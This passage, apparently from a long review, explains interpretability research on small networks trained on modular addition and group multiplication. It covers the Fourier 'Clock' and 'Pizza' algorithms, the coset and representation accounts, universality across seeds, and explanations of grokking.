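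The same frequencies appear later in the network. As a and b vary, the attention of one head oscillates at frequency 35, and the activity of one neuron at frequency 42. A two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits over all pairs (a, b) has only 20 sizeable components. These are the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues looked for further evidence that the network uses the angle-addition identities, since periodic activity alone doesn't show this. They multiplied together the two matrices between the neurons and the logits. (A path also bypasses the MLP layer, but removing it left accuracy unchanged.) The resulting map has 113 rows and 512 columns, so it could depend on as many as 113 independent directions in the neurons' activity. It depends almost entirely on ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder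 has a norm below 0.55% of the full map's.

They then checked the neurons' output along those ten directions. The identity for the cosine of a sum requires the two products to have weights of equal size and opposite sign. At frequency 41 the weights were 44.8 and −44.8, and at frequency 14 they were 44.6 and −43.6. The pair that differed most in size, at frequency 52, was 60.5 and −65.5. In each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation across inputs.

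Individual neurons are less regular than these directions. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a formula containing a constant, the sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, and the products of those sines and cosines. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the formula accounted for more than 85% of the variation. The neurons form groups by frequency, and each group affects the logits only through waves of its own frequency.

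Two of the four attention heads also do some of the multiplying. In each, the attention to *a* depends on both numbers in waves of a single frequency, and that attention multiplies a copied vector that also contains waves of that frequency. The other two heads use all five frequencies, and their attention always adds up to nearly the same total, so together they just make the embedding larger.

Finally, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network's activity and measured the loss:

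| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output map reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
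| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Several of the replacements lowered the loss, which suggests that much of what they deleted was noise. The weighted sum of cosines has only five adjustable numbers, yet it accounts for 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million logits.

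Some of these ablations are unusual. To remove a frequency from the logits, the researchers ran the network on all 12,769 pairs, put the results in a table and subtracted a wave from the table, without switching off any part of the network. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who led the work, called this kind of step "reasonable to take issue with". The tests on the ten directions avoid this problem because they can act on the neurons' activity for one input at a time. Their results agree with those of the other tests.

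### How the neurons multiply

Nanda and colleagues, who write that they fully reverse engineered the algorithm, describe the waves that enter and leave the MLP layer but don't explain how its ReLU neurons turn one set into the other. This step involves multiplication, and it isn't obvious how ReLUs could multiply by setting negative values to zero.

ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part only passes sums along. The |x|/2 part bends, and a bent function of a sum contains products of the things summed, much as (u + v)² contains 2uv. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), an earlier write-up, Nanda gives an approximation for one typical case:

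ReLU(0.5 + cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(w_k a) + 0.695 cos(w_k b) + 0.43 cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b)

The last term is the product that the algorithm needs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment. The researchers trained two-layer networks with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other functions. The networks still added perfectly with various functions that, like |x|, have a part symmetric around zero. Accuracy fell almost to zero with x or x³, which have no such part.

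The unwanted terms still have to go. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how this happens in a simpler kind of transformer, in which the attention to each number is fixed at one half and the MLP layer has to do all the multiplying. The modulus was 59. Each neuron there has a main frequency k and a phase φ, which shifts its wave along the circle. Its activity is roughly ReLU(cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)), times a factor that depends on a − b, and its effect on the logit of c is proportional to cos(w_k c + 2φ). The phases of the different neurons spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such neurons therefore approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

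∫ ReLU(cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The sum over neurons approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve. Everything except the desired wave averages out, which leaves the score that the algorithm requires. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if a two-layer ReLU network has cosine weights with random phases, and each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, then the probability that the network gives the correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof does not establish whether training will produce such weights.

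Yip and colleagues also tried to prove from the weights alone that the integral is accurate, without running the network on every input. Testing every input can confirm that a network works even if no one fully understands why. The lowest limit they could prove for the error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the measured error was 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to what they still don't understand about how the rectangles' errors cancel.

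### How far one small network can be a guide

Some details of the original network also remain unexplained. Nanda did not know why the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use, or what purpose a group of always-active neurons serves, since ReLU never changes their values. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda describes the work mainly as proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and thinks people often overrate the algorithm itself.

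The case shows that gradient descent can produce a compact, exact procedure that nobody wrote into the training program. A lookup table could not have answered the roughly 8,900 sums missing from the training data. The researchers checked all 12,769 sums, so there is no untested input on which the network might behave differently.

It is much weaker evidence about other networks. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random starting weights, amounts of training data and moduli, and with two-layer transformers. Every network that used weight decay and learned to generalize had some version of the same algorithm. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were messier, and their embeddings did not concentrate on a few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent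 network, which has no attention heads. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, reports that small changes to the setup can lead to a different algorithm. The transformers that Yip and colleagues studied use such a variant.

Nanda also considers this network unusually easy to read, because it is small and its task has a clean mathematical structure. It therefore doesn't show how often the mechanisms of larger models are this legible. But a toy network can suggest what to look for in them. For example, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* lists several studies that found numbers represented on circles in large language models.

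### Could anyone have predicted it?

Nanda did not foresee the algorithm, which he told AXRP was "emphatically not obvious in foresight." After his collaborator Tom Lieberum noticed that the network's activity was strongly periodic, Nanda studied the weights for a week and a half before he worked out what the network was doing, then refined the explanation for another week or two. He agreed with the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that the method made a lot of sense once one had seen it.

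The mathematics is old. The angle-addition identities are school trigonometry, and angles are a natural way to represent numbers that wrap around. The Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* introduces the algorithm as a version of the familiar clock picture of modular addition, but calls it remarkable that transformers learn it. Goodfire says that using a set of circles to represent a number probably looks alien but is a common mathematical technique. Engineers have long used the Fourier transform to turn an operation called convolution into multiplication, and modular addition is a simple case of convolution. If a and b are written as lists with a single 1 in position a or b and zeros elsewhere, their convolution around the circle has its 1 in position a + b.

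So a mathematician with only the training setup could have listed this algorithm as a candidate. Nanda says a researcher at DeepMind came up with it independently, which he takes as a sign that the idea doesn't require a unique flash of insight. But he doesn't report that anyone predicted in advance that training would produce it. Showing that a method would work is easier than showing that gradient descent will arrive at it rather than a lookup table or some other procedure. Theorists have since derived Fourier features from the training setup under simplifying assumptions, but they already knew the answer. These derivations also have limits, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task does not always converge to one frequency.

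*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that a language model's training objective reveals little about how the model performs its task. The same is true of the modular addition network, since its loss contains nothing about circles. But the table of sums has a cyclic structure, and anyone looking for a good way to represent the numbers could have found one there.

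The details would have been harder to guess than the general idea. Nanda expected attention to do the multiplying, since a head already multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, and was very surprised that ReLU neurons did so as well. The choice of frequencies would have been even harder to guess, because nothing in the setup makes one more likely than another. Suppose we rename every number x as 14x modulo 113. Every correct sum remains correct, because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b), so the full addition table is unchanged. The initial weights and the sample of training sums are random, so neither favours the old names over the new ones. But renaming turns a wave of frequency 14 into a wave of frequency 1. The same argument works for any pair of frequencies, so all 56 must be equally likely before the random draws are known.

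In four further runs with different random draws, Nanda and colleagues found three or four key frequencies each time, and the sets differed from run to run. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and found the key frequencies spread roughly evenly over all possible values. Someone who knew the whole setup except the random draws might have predicted circles, but not the specific frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

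## Training the same task many times: does the same algorithm return?

To find out how much of a network's algorithm comes from the task and architecture and how much from chance, researchers train many networks on the same task, changing the random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and other random draws), the hyperparameters or the architecture. If the algorithm changes when only the seed does, the rest of the setup did not determine it, but if the same algorithm keeps returning, the setup probably favours it, at least over the range the researchers tried. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar mechanisms.

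### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds two numbers by adding their angles. Zhong and colleagues call this method Clock. Others used a method that they call Pizza, which also places the numbers on circles but then works inside the circle:

1. Find the point halfway between a and b.
2. Find the line through the centre of the circle on which that point lies. All pairs with the same sum give points on the same line.
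3. Give each candidate answer a score according to how well its line fits.

On a 12-hour clock, for example, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both make 6, and the point halfway between the two numbers in each pair lies in the direction of 3. The sum 7 + 11 also makes 6, but its halfway point lies in the opposite direction, toward 9. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions as the same. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

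Absolute values solve this problem. If the halfway point is at distance r from the centre and at angle t, its coordinates are r cos t and r sin t, and

|r cos t| − |r sin t| ≈ r cos 2t

Doubling the angle turns both 3 o'clock (90°) and 9 o'clock (270°) into 6 o'clock (180°), the correct answer. The same method with the axes rotated by 45° gives r sin 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Clock, by contrast, has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention makes easier.

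With w_k = 2πk/59, the scores for candidate c at frequency k are:

Clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The extra factor in Pizza is the distance r. On the 12-hour clock, r is 1 for 3 + 3, 0.87 for 2 + 4 and 0.5 for 1 + 5. For 0 + 6 it is 0, because the halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. A single Pizza circle therefore fails on numbers that are opposite or nearly opposite each other. Several circles help because two numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another.

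### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues measured these differences in two networks, one with ordinary attention and one in which attention was constant:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's logit responds to small changes in a's embedding and in b's. Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should be identical. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct answer's logit depends mainly on a − b, as the extra factor in Pizza implies. All three measurements indicate Pizza in the network with constant attention and Clock in the other. When the researchers kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99%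 of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these two extremes by varying the attention rate, a setting that mixes constant attention (at 0) with ordinary attention (at 1). Networks with low rates mostly learned Pizza and those with high rates mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp changeover. In wider networks, the changeover came at a higher rate. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

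These comparisons cover a minority of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms that use these shapes for future study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The low pass rates are a reason to be careful with that claim, although a network that fails the test may still use waves that are less pure.

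### From clocks to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, subject to a few conditions. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups. Their main example was S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

They proposed a general algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation. S₅ has a short list of basic representations, including the "sign" and the "standard". The sign representation assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The standard representation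 uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse matrix of each candidate c. The sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries is largest when c is correct. The sign alone can't identify the answer, because 60 elements share each value.

Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in all seven groups and both architectures they tried. But 50 networks trained on S₅ with different seeds varied in which representations they used and how many. The sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and one never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to use only the simplest representations that could solve the task, with matrices no larger than 4 × 4, but some used 5 × 5 matrices. They concluded that the evidence supports "weak universality",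 in which networks share a family of mechanisms, but not "strong universality", in which they use the same members of that family.

### Cosets or representations?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S₅ experiment with the same setup but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Instead, they describe neurons that test simple facts about where a permutation moves objects.

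Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in position 1 to position k, and the second moves the object in position m to position 5. If k = m, the combined rearrangement moves the object in position 1 to position 5. A neuron can test whether k = m by adding a number that depends only on k to one that depends only on m. If k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, and m gives the same numbers with opposite signs, the sum is zero exactly when k = m. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with all signs reversed is needed to detect them. The 25 facts of the form "position i goes to position j" together identify every rearrangement. The rearrangements that share such a fact form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

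In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆ (the same task with six objects), more than 99% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the negative sums, cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argue that the coset account explains this drop and the representation account does not. They attribute the earlier evidence for representations to the fact that functions that are constant on cosets also concentrate on certain representations.

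Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter by proof in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. A good explanation of a network should make it possible to guarantee the network's accuracy faster than by testing all 14,400 input pairs. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealized network, checks that network quickly, and calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealized network's.

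Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In the standard representation, each matrix rearranges the same five vectors. A complete circuit has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. These neurons' weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found.

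This account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time that full testing took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and many of these lacked some of the pairs or combined them inconsistently. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, but this does not refute it, because the proof may have translated it poorly. The causal tests by Stander and colleagues are also weaker evidence for the coset account than they seem, because Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which that account could not be true.

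Their account also suggests why some representations are more common than others. A variant of the standard representation has matrices of the same size, but its smallest set of vectors has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 pairs instead of 25. Chughtai and colleagues' earlier ranking of representations by frequency matches the order of these set sizes.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the group's table to calculate, before training, which parts of the embedding space could support a solution. For S₅, the calculation left two minimal candidates and did not favor either. The same candidate won in all 20 networks trained from different seeds. A random start puts about 13% of the embedding in each candidate's part of the space. Raising the losing candidate's share to 15% reversed the result in three of ten runs, and raising it to 18% did so in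 all ten. An outcome can therefore recur on every ordinary seed and still depend on a small feature of the initial weights. Jeong and colleagues do not know why one candidate normally wins. Their result is compatible with the variety that Chughtai and colleagues saw, because Jeong and colleagues recorded only which of two candidates won, while the earlier study counted every representation with a noticeable effect on the logits.

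### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock, Pizza and simpler networks without attention all carry out the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. For example, to add 9 and 13 modulo 15, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. The answer has remainder 1 when divided by 3, so it is 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. It has remainder 2 when divided by 5, so it is 2, 7 or 12. Each of these lists is a coset, and only 7 is in both.

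A prime modulus can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues define an "approximate coset" as a set of numbers that are neighbours on one of the network's circles. For example, if the answer on a 13-hour clock is 10, its neighbours at frequency 1 are 9 and 11. At frequency 5, they are 2 and 5, because multiplying 2, 10 and 5 by 5 gives 10, 11 and 12 modulo 13. If one group of neurons supports 9, 10 and 11 and another supports 2, 10 and 5, only 10 is supported by both. Real neurons respond to wider stretches of the circle, and more weakly towards the edges, so a network needs to add up the support from more frequencies.

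The number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Under the theorem of McCracken and colleagues, six random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other by at least a tenth of its own score. Ten are enough for a modulus of 12,769, which is 113 squared. The theorem assumes that every frequency contributes a cosine of equal size.

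In experiments with one to four layers, the input to almost every first-layer neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, both at the same frequency. With modulus 66, the networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than they learned other frequencies. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding learn nearly every possible frequency, but adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, for reasons that remain unexplained.

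Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. In both the Clock and Pizza models, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. This is good evidence that the two models have more in common than their names suggest, but it concerns only the neurons' inputs. The models' logits still depended on a − b to very different degrees.

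McCracken and colleagues accept that the networks differ in their details, and compare them to programs that implement the same search algorithm but store their data differently. Their template is quite loose, since any network that adds up waves at several frequencies already meets most of the template's requirements.

### The same sums in pictures

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) changed the objective as well as the architecture. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained one on pictures of two letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

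With one fixed picture per letter, the model relied on four frequencies, and the products of waves at the input to its MLP layer matched the trigonometric identities for adding angles. For each frequency, the expected products accounted for 87% to 96% of the variation in the signals the researchers extracted. The researchers knew from earlier work what to look for, so this was a test of whether a known mechanism would return. It did, in a model that outputs pixels instead of scores for 23 answers.

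With 256 different pictures per letter, the original one-layer architecture never learned to generalize, even when the researchers made it wider. Adding an MLP layer before the attention layer raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 94%, apparently because the new layer grouped different pictures of the same letter. The new model did the arithmetic early in the drawing process. When the researchers inserted a wrong letter at step 20 of 50 or later, the model never corrected it.

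### Similar loss, different behaviour

Clock and Pizza can both give the right answer to every possible sum, but in other tasks the algorithm a network learns affects how it handles unfamiliar inputs. In one small experiment, a researcher trained two attention-only transformers on 24-letter strings, each a random six-letter block repeated four times. One transformer had two layers, and the other had one layer with the modified keys of Olsson and colleagues, which include information about the preceding token. Their losses on new strings of the same kind were similar, at 1.40 and 1.24.

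The weights suggested that the two-layer model copied from the first place where a pattern had occurred and the one-layer model from the most recent. The researcher therefore predicted that, on strings that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, the two-layer model would continue with the first block and the one-layer model with the second. The two-layer model's loss was 0.73 on continuations that repeated the first block and 6.42 on those that repeated the second. The one-layer model's losses were 0.99 and 0.73, a much milder preference in the other direction. This is only one pair of tiny models, but the researcher made the prediction from their weights, and their similar losses did not reveal the difference.

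### The level of description

Whether the training setup determines the algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Most of the modular addition networks that researchers have analysed in detail use waves at several frequencies. How a network combines the waves varies with its attention and width, and the frequencies vary with the random seed. The question becomes trivial at the extremes of detail, since all successful networks compute a + b modulo n and practically no two have the same weights.

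Researchers have usually chosen a level after looking at the networks. McCracken and colleagues say they first expected networks with a composite modulus to use the exact Chinese remainder theorem. They found that many networks had only one frequency that divided the modulus, while their other frequencies did not, so they widened the definition of a coset to cover both kinds. Revising a hypothesis this way is normal, and the wider definition led to a testable claim about the number of frequencies. But its fit to the networks that prompted it is weak evidence that the setup determines the algorithm.

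Predictions made at a fixed level of description can fail, as Chughtai and colleagues' expectation about simple representations did. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets. Testing this will require a definition of "approximate coset" that covers other groups, and the result will be more convincing if researchers write that definition before examining the networks.

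## Recording training step by step: grokking and the sudden arrival of induction heads

Comparing finished networks shows which mechanisms recur. To see how training produces them, researchers save checkpoints and repeat their measurements on each one. They have done this most thoroughly for two abrupt changes: grokking, the long-delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples, and the appearance of induction heads early in the training of language models.

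### A run that nobody stopped

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. They were training a small transformer on modular arithmetic when a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. Automatic tests later showed that the network had become accurate on problems that weren't in its training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, team leader Alethea Power said in a 2022 talk that the team "got lucky."

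In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on part of the table for a mathematical operation and tested it on the rest. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved for 100,000 updates and took nearly a million to reach the same level. The loss on unseen problems got worse, rising from about update 100 to update 100,000 before it fell. Engineers normally stop training when they see such a rise.

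The delay was longest when the network had barely enough data. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table for the group S₅, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on training and unseen problems rose nearly together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed. On some tasks, the network did not generalize within the allotted time. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even when it trained on 95% of the table.

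Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights, which showed the numbers arranged in a circle and the permutations of S₅ grouped by coset. They did not work out what algorithm used these arrangements.

### Progress measures

The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart, which adds modulo 113 using waves at five key frequencies, generalized after about 10,000 updates. Once they knew the frequencies, they could go back through the checkpoints and apply two ablations to each:

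- Restricted loss: keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, delete everything else from the logits, and measure the loss. It is low if the Fourier circuit already works on its own.
- Excluded loss: delete the key frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training sums. It is low if the network can still answer those sums from memory.

A simplified model shows what these two measures pick up. Suppose the logits are the sum of a Fourier part and a memorizing part. On a training sum, both parts raise the logit of the right answer. On an unseen sum, the Fourier part raises the right answer and the memorizing part raises some wrong one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, simulated grokking with a model of this form. With 113 possible answers, and made-up strengths for the two parts, the measurements come out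 as follows:

| Fourier part | Memorizing part | Training loss | Accuracy on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.005 | 0% | 3.74 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.005 | 0% | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.005 | 100% | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.005 | 100% | 0.01 | 3.74 |

The training loss stays flat, and accuracy on unseen sums jumps when the Fourier part overtakes the memorizing part. The restricted and excluded losses change throughout.

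In the real network, Nanda and colleagues found three phases:

1. **Memorization** (up to update 1,400). The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, while the restricted loss stays high. The network is fitting its training sums without the key frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation** (updates 1,400 to 9,400). The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is shifting from memory to the Fourier circuit. The training loss and the test loss both stay flat. The weights shrink.
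3. **Cleanup** (updates 9,400 to 14,000). The test loss suddenly drops. The weights shrink faster, and the embedding and output weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay is removing what remains of the memorized answers.

The circuit therefore grew for thousands of updates while the test curve showed no improvement. An experiment described in Quanta Magazine fits the idea that the network discards its memorized answers. A group at the University of Maryland put wrong answers into the training data. The network first learned them along with the rest, but after grokking it could answer even those problems correctly.

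Nobody could have used the progress measures to watch the circuit grow during that first run. Computing them requires the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network, and another random seed would give different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### Why the memorized answers lose out

The phases leave open why training kept changing a network whose training loss was already tiny. Varma and colleagues explain this by comparing the efficiency of the two solutions. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits from weights of the same overall size. Even when every training answer is right, the loss keeps falling as the right answer's logit pulls further ahead, so reducing the loss pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. The upward push strengthens the more efficient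 circuit more, and weight decay weakens it less, so Varma and colleagues expect it to grow at the expense of the other.

For grokking to occur, the generalizing circuit must also be learned more slowly than the memorizing one. In the simulation, when both circuits were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell immediately. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

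The size of the training set decides which circuit is more efficient. Memorizing one more example takes extra weight, whereas the Fourier circuit already gives the right answer. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient with very few examples, and the Fourier circuit should be more efficient above some critical number. Varma and colleagues checked the premise by training networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier circuit did not.

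They then used the theory to predict two behaviours that nobody had reported. The first, "ungrokking", should happen if a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, because memorizing so few examples takes smaller weights than the general solution. They trained networks on the full table of sums modulo 113 and then on small parts of it. When the part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero. This threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory also predicts, because weight decay penalizes the memorizing and generalizing circuits alike.

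"Semi-grokking" is a late rise to middling accuracy. In theory, it could occur near the critical size if the two circuits end up equally strong, though one circuit might dominate instead. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 sums, at least six clearly ended this way, including one that settled at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of updates before they generalized fully.

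These predictions could have failed, and they are the best evidence for the theory. But they only cover how accuracy responds to a change in the amount of data. The theory's generalizing circuit could be anything that works on unseen sums and needs small enough weights. To tell the two circuits apart in their networks, Varma and colleagues had to use the Fourier description that Nanda and colleagues had already extracted. Someone with this theory in 2021 might have expected a network to replace memorized answers with something more compact, but could not have derived from it that the replacement would add by rotation.

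### Grokking without weight decay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already proposed an explanation based on the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. The training loss plotted against this norm typically looks like an L, low everywhere above a certain size, and the test loss looks like a U, low only in a middle range. A network with large weights can fit its training examples quickly but generalizes only after its weights shrink into that range. They used this explanation to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks.

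Both explanations make weight decay important, but experiments conflict on whether grokking needs it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, yet Power and colleagues had used none in their million-update run. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) rejects the cleanup explanation because its networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing. This result shows that grokking can happen without shrinking weights, but it doesn't settle whether weight decay drove the change in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

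Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced much of this conflict to computer arithmetic. Once a network gets all its training examples right, it can lower the loss by multiplying every logit by the same number, which changes none of its answers. They found that the gradient then points largely in this direction, so the logits grow and little else improves. Eventually rounding stops the process. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. A wrong answer's term in the softmax is that small once its logit is 16 below the right answer's. When every wrong answer's term is lost to rounding, the computed loss on that example is exactly zero and the right answer's logit gets no gradient.

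This happens sooner with smaller training sets, which would explain why regularization seems essential with little data and unnecessary with more. Prieto and colleagues tested the idea by replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 then grokked without weight decay, and their weights grew substantially. The delay disappeared when they changed the update rule to discard the part of the gradient that only scales the logits. It also disappeared when they wrote each number as a random 14-digit binary code instead of giving it its own input, so the delay is not inherent in modular addition.

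The weight norm can still matter a great deal in networks where it controls the size of the outputs. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first let small MLPs train freely on modular addition and recorded the norm at the moment each one generalized. For a given task and weight decay, it varied by only 1% to 2% as they changed the amount of data. This looks like a threshold. But when they rescaled the weights after every update to hold the norm at a chosen value, the networks generalized at whatever value they chose. Only the waiting time changed, and it did so exponentially:

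time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Here ρ is the chosen norm divided by the norm at which the network would have generalized by itself. Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubles the wait. Rescaling the weights once made little difference, because training soon undid it. The law also held in an attention model, with a steeper exponent, but normalizing the activity inside the model changed the effect. The law held only partly on a different task, sparse parity.

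A companion paper, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), covers ordinary training, in which the norm is free to shrink. For plain gradient descent, with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing scales as

(1 / ηλ) × log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

where the two norms are those of the memorizing and the generalizing solution. The logarithm is what one would expect from weight decay, which removes a fixed fraction of every weight at each update. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the fraction is 0.1%, so weight decay alone would halve the weights in about 690 updates and quarter them in about 1,380. In 293 runs on three tasks, the delay varied with learning rate, weight decay and the norm ratio much as the formula says. This goes some way towards the forecast of timing that Nanda and colleagues lacked, though the formula needs the norm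 of a solution that training has not yet reached.

Other theoretical work describes the delay between memorization and generalization. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proved that when the learning rate and weight decay are extremely small, training after memorization amounts to making the weights as small as possible while keeping the training loss at zero. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model with one useful feature among irrelevant ones, and calculates the delay even without weight decay. In that model, the weight on the useful feature can be close to its ideal value while leftovers from fitting the irrelevant features still lower accuracy, as in the cleanup phase.

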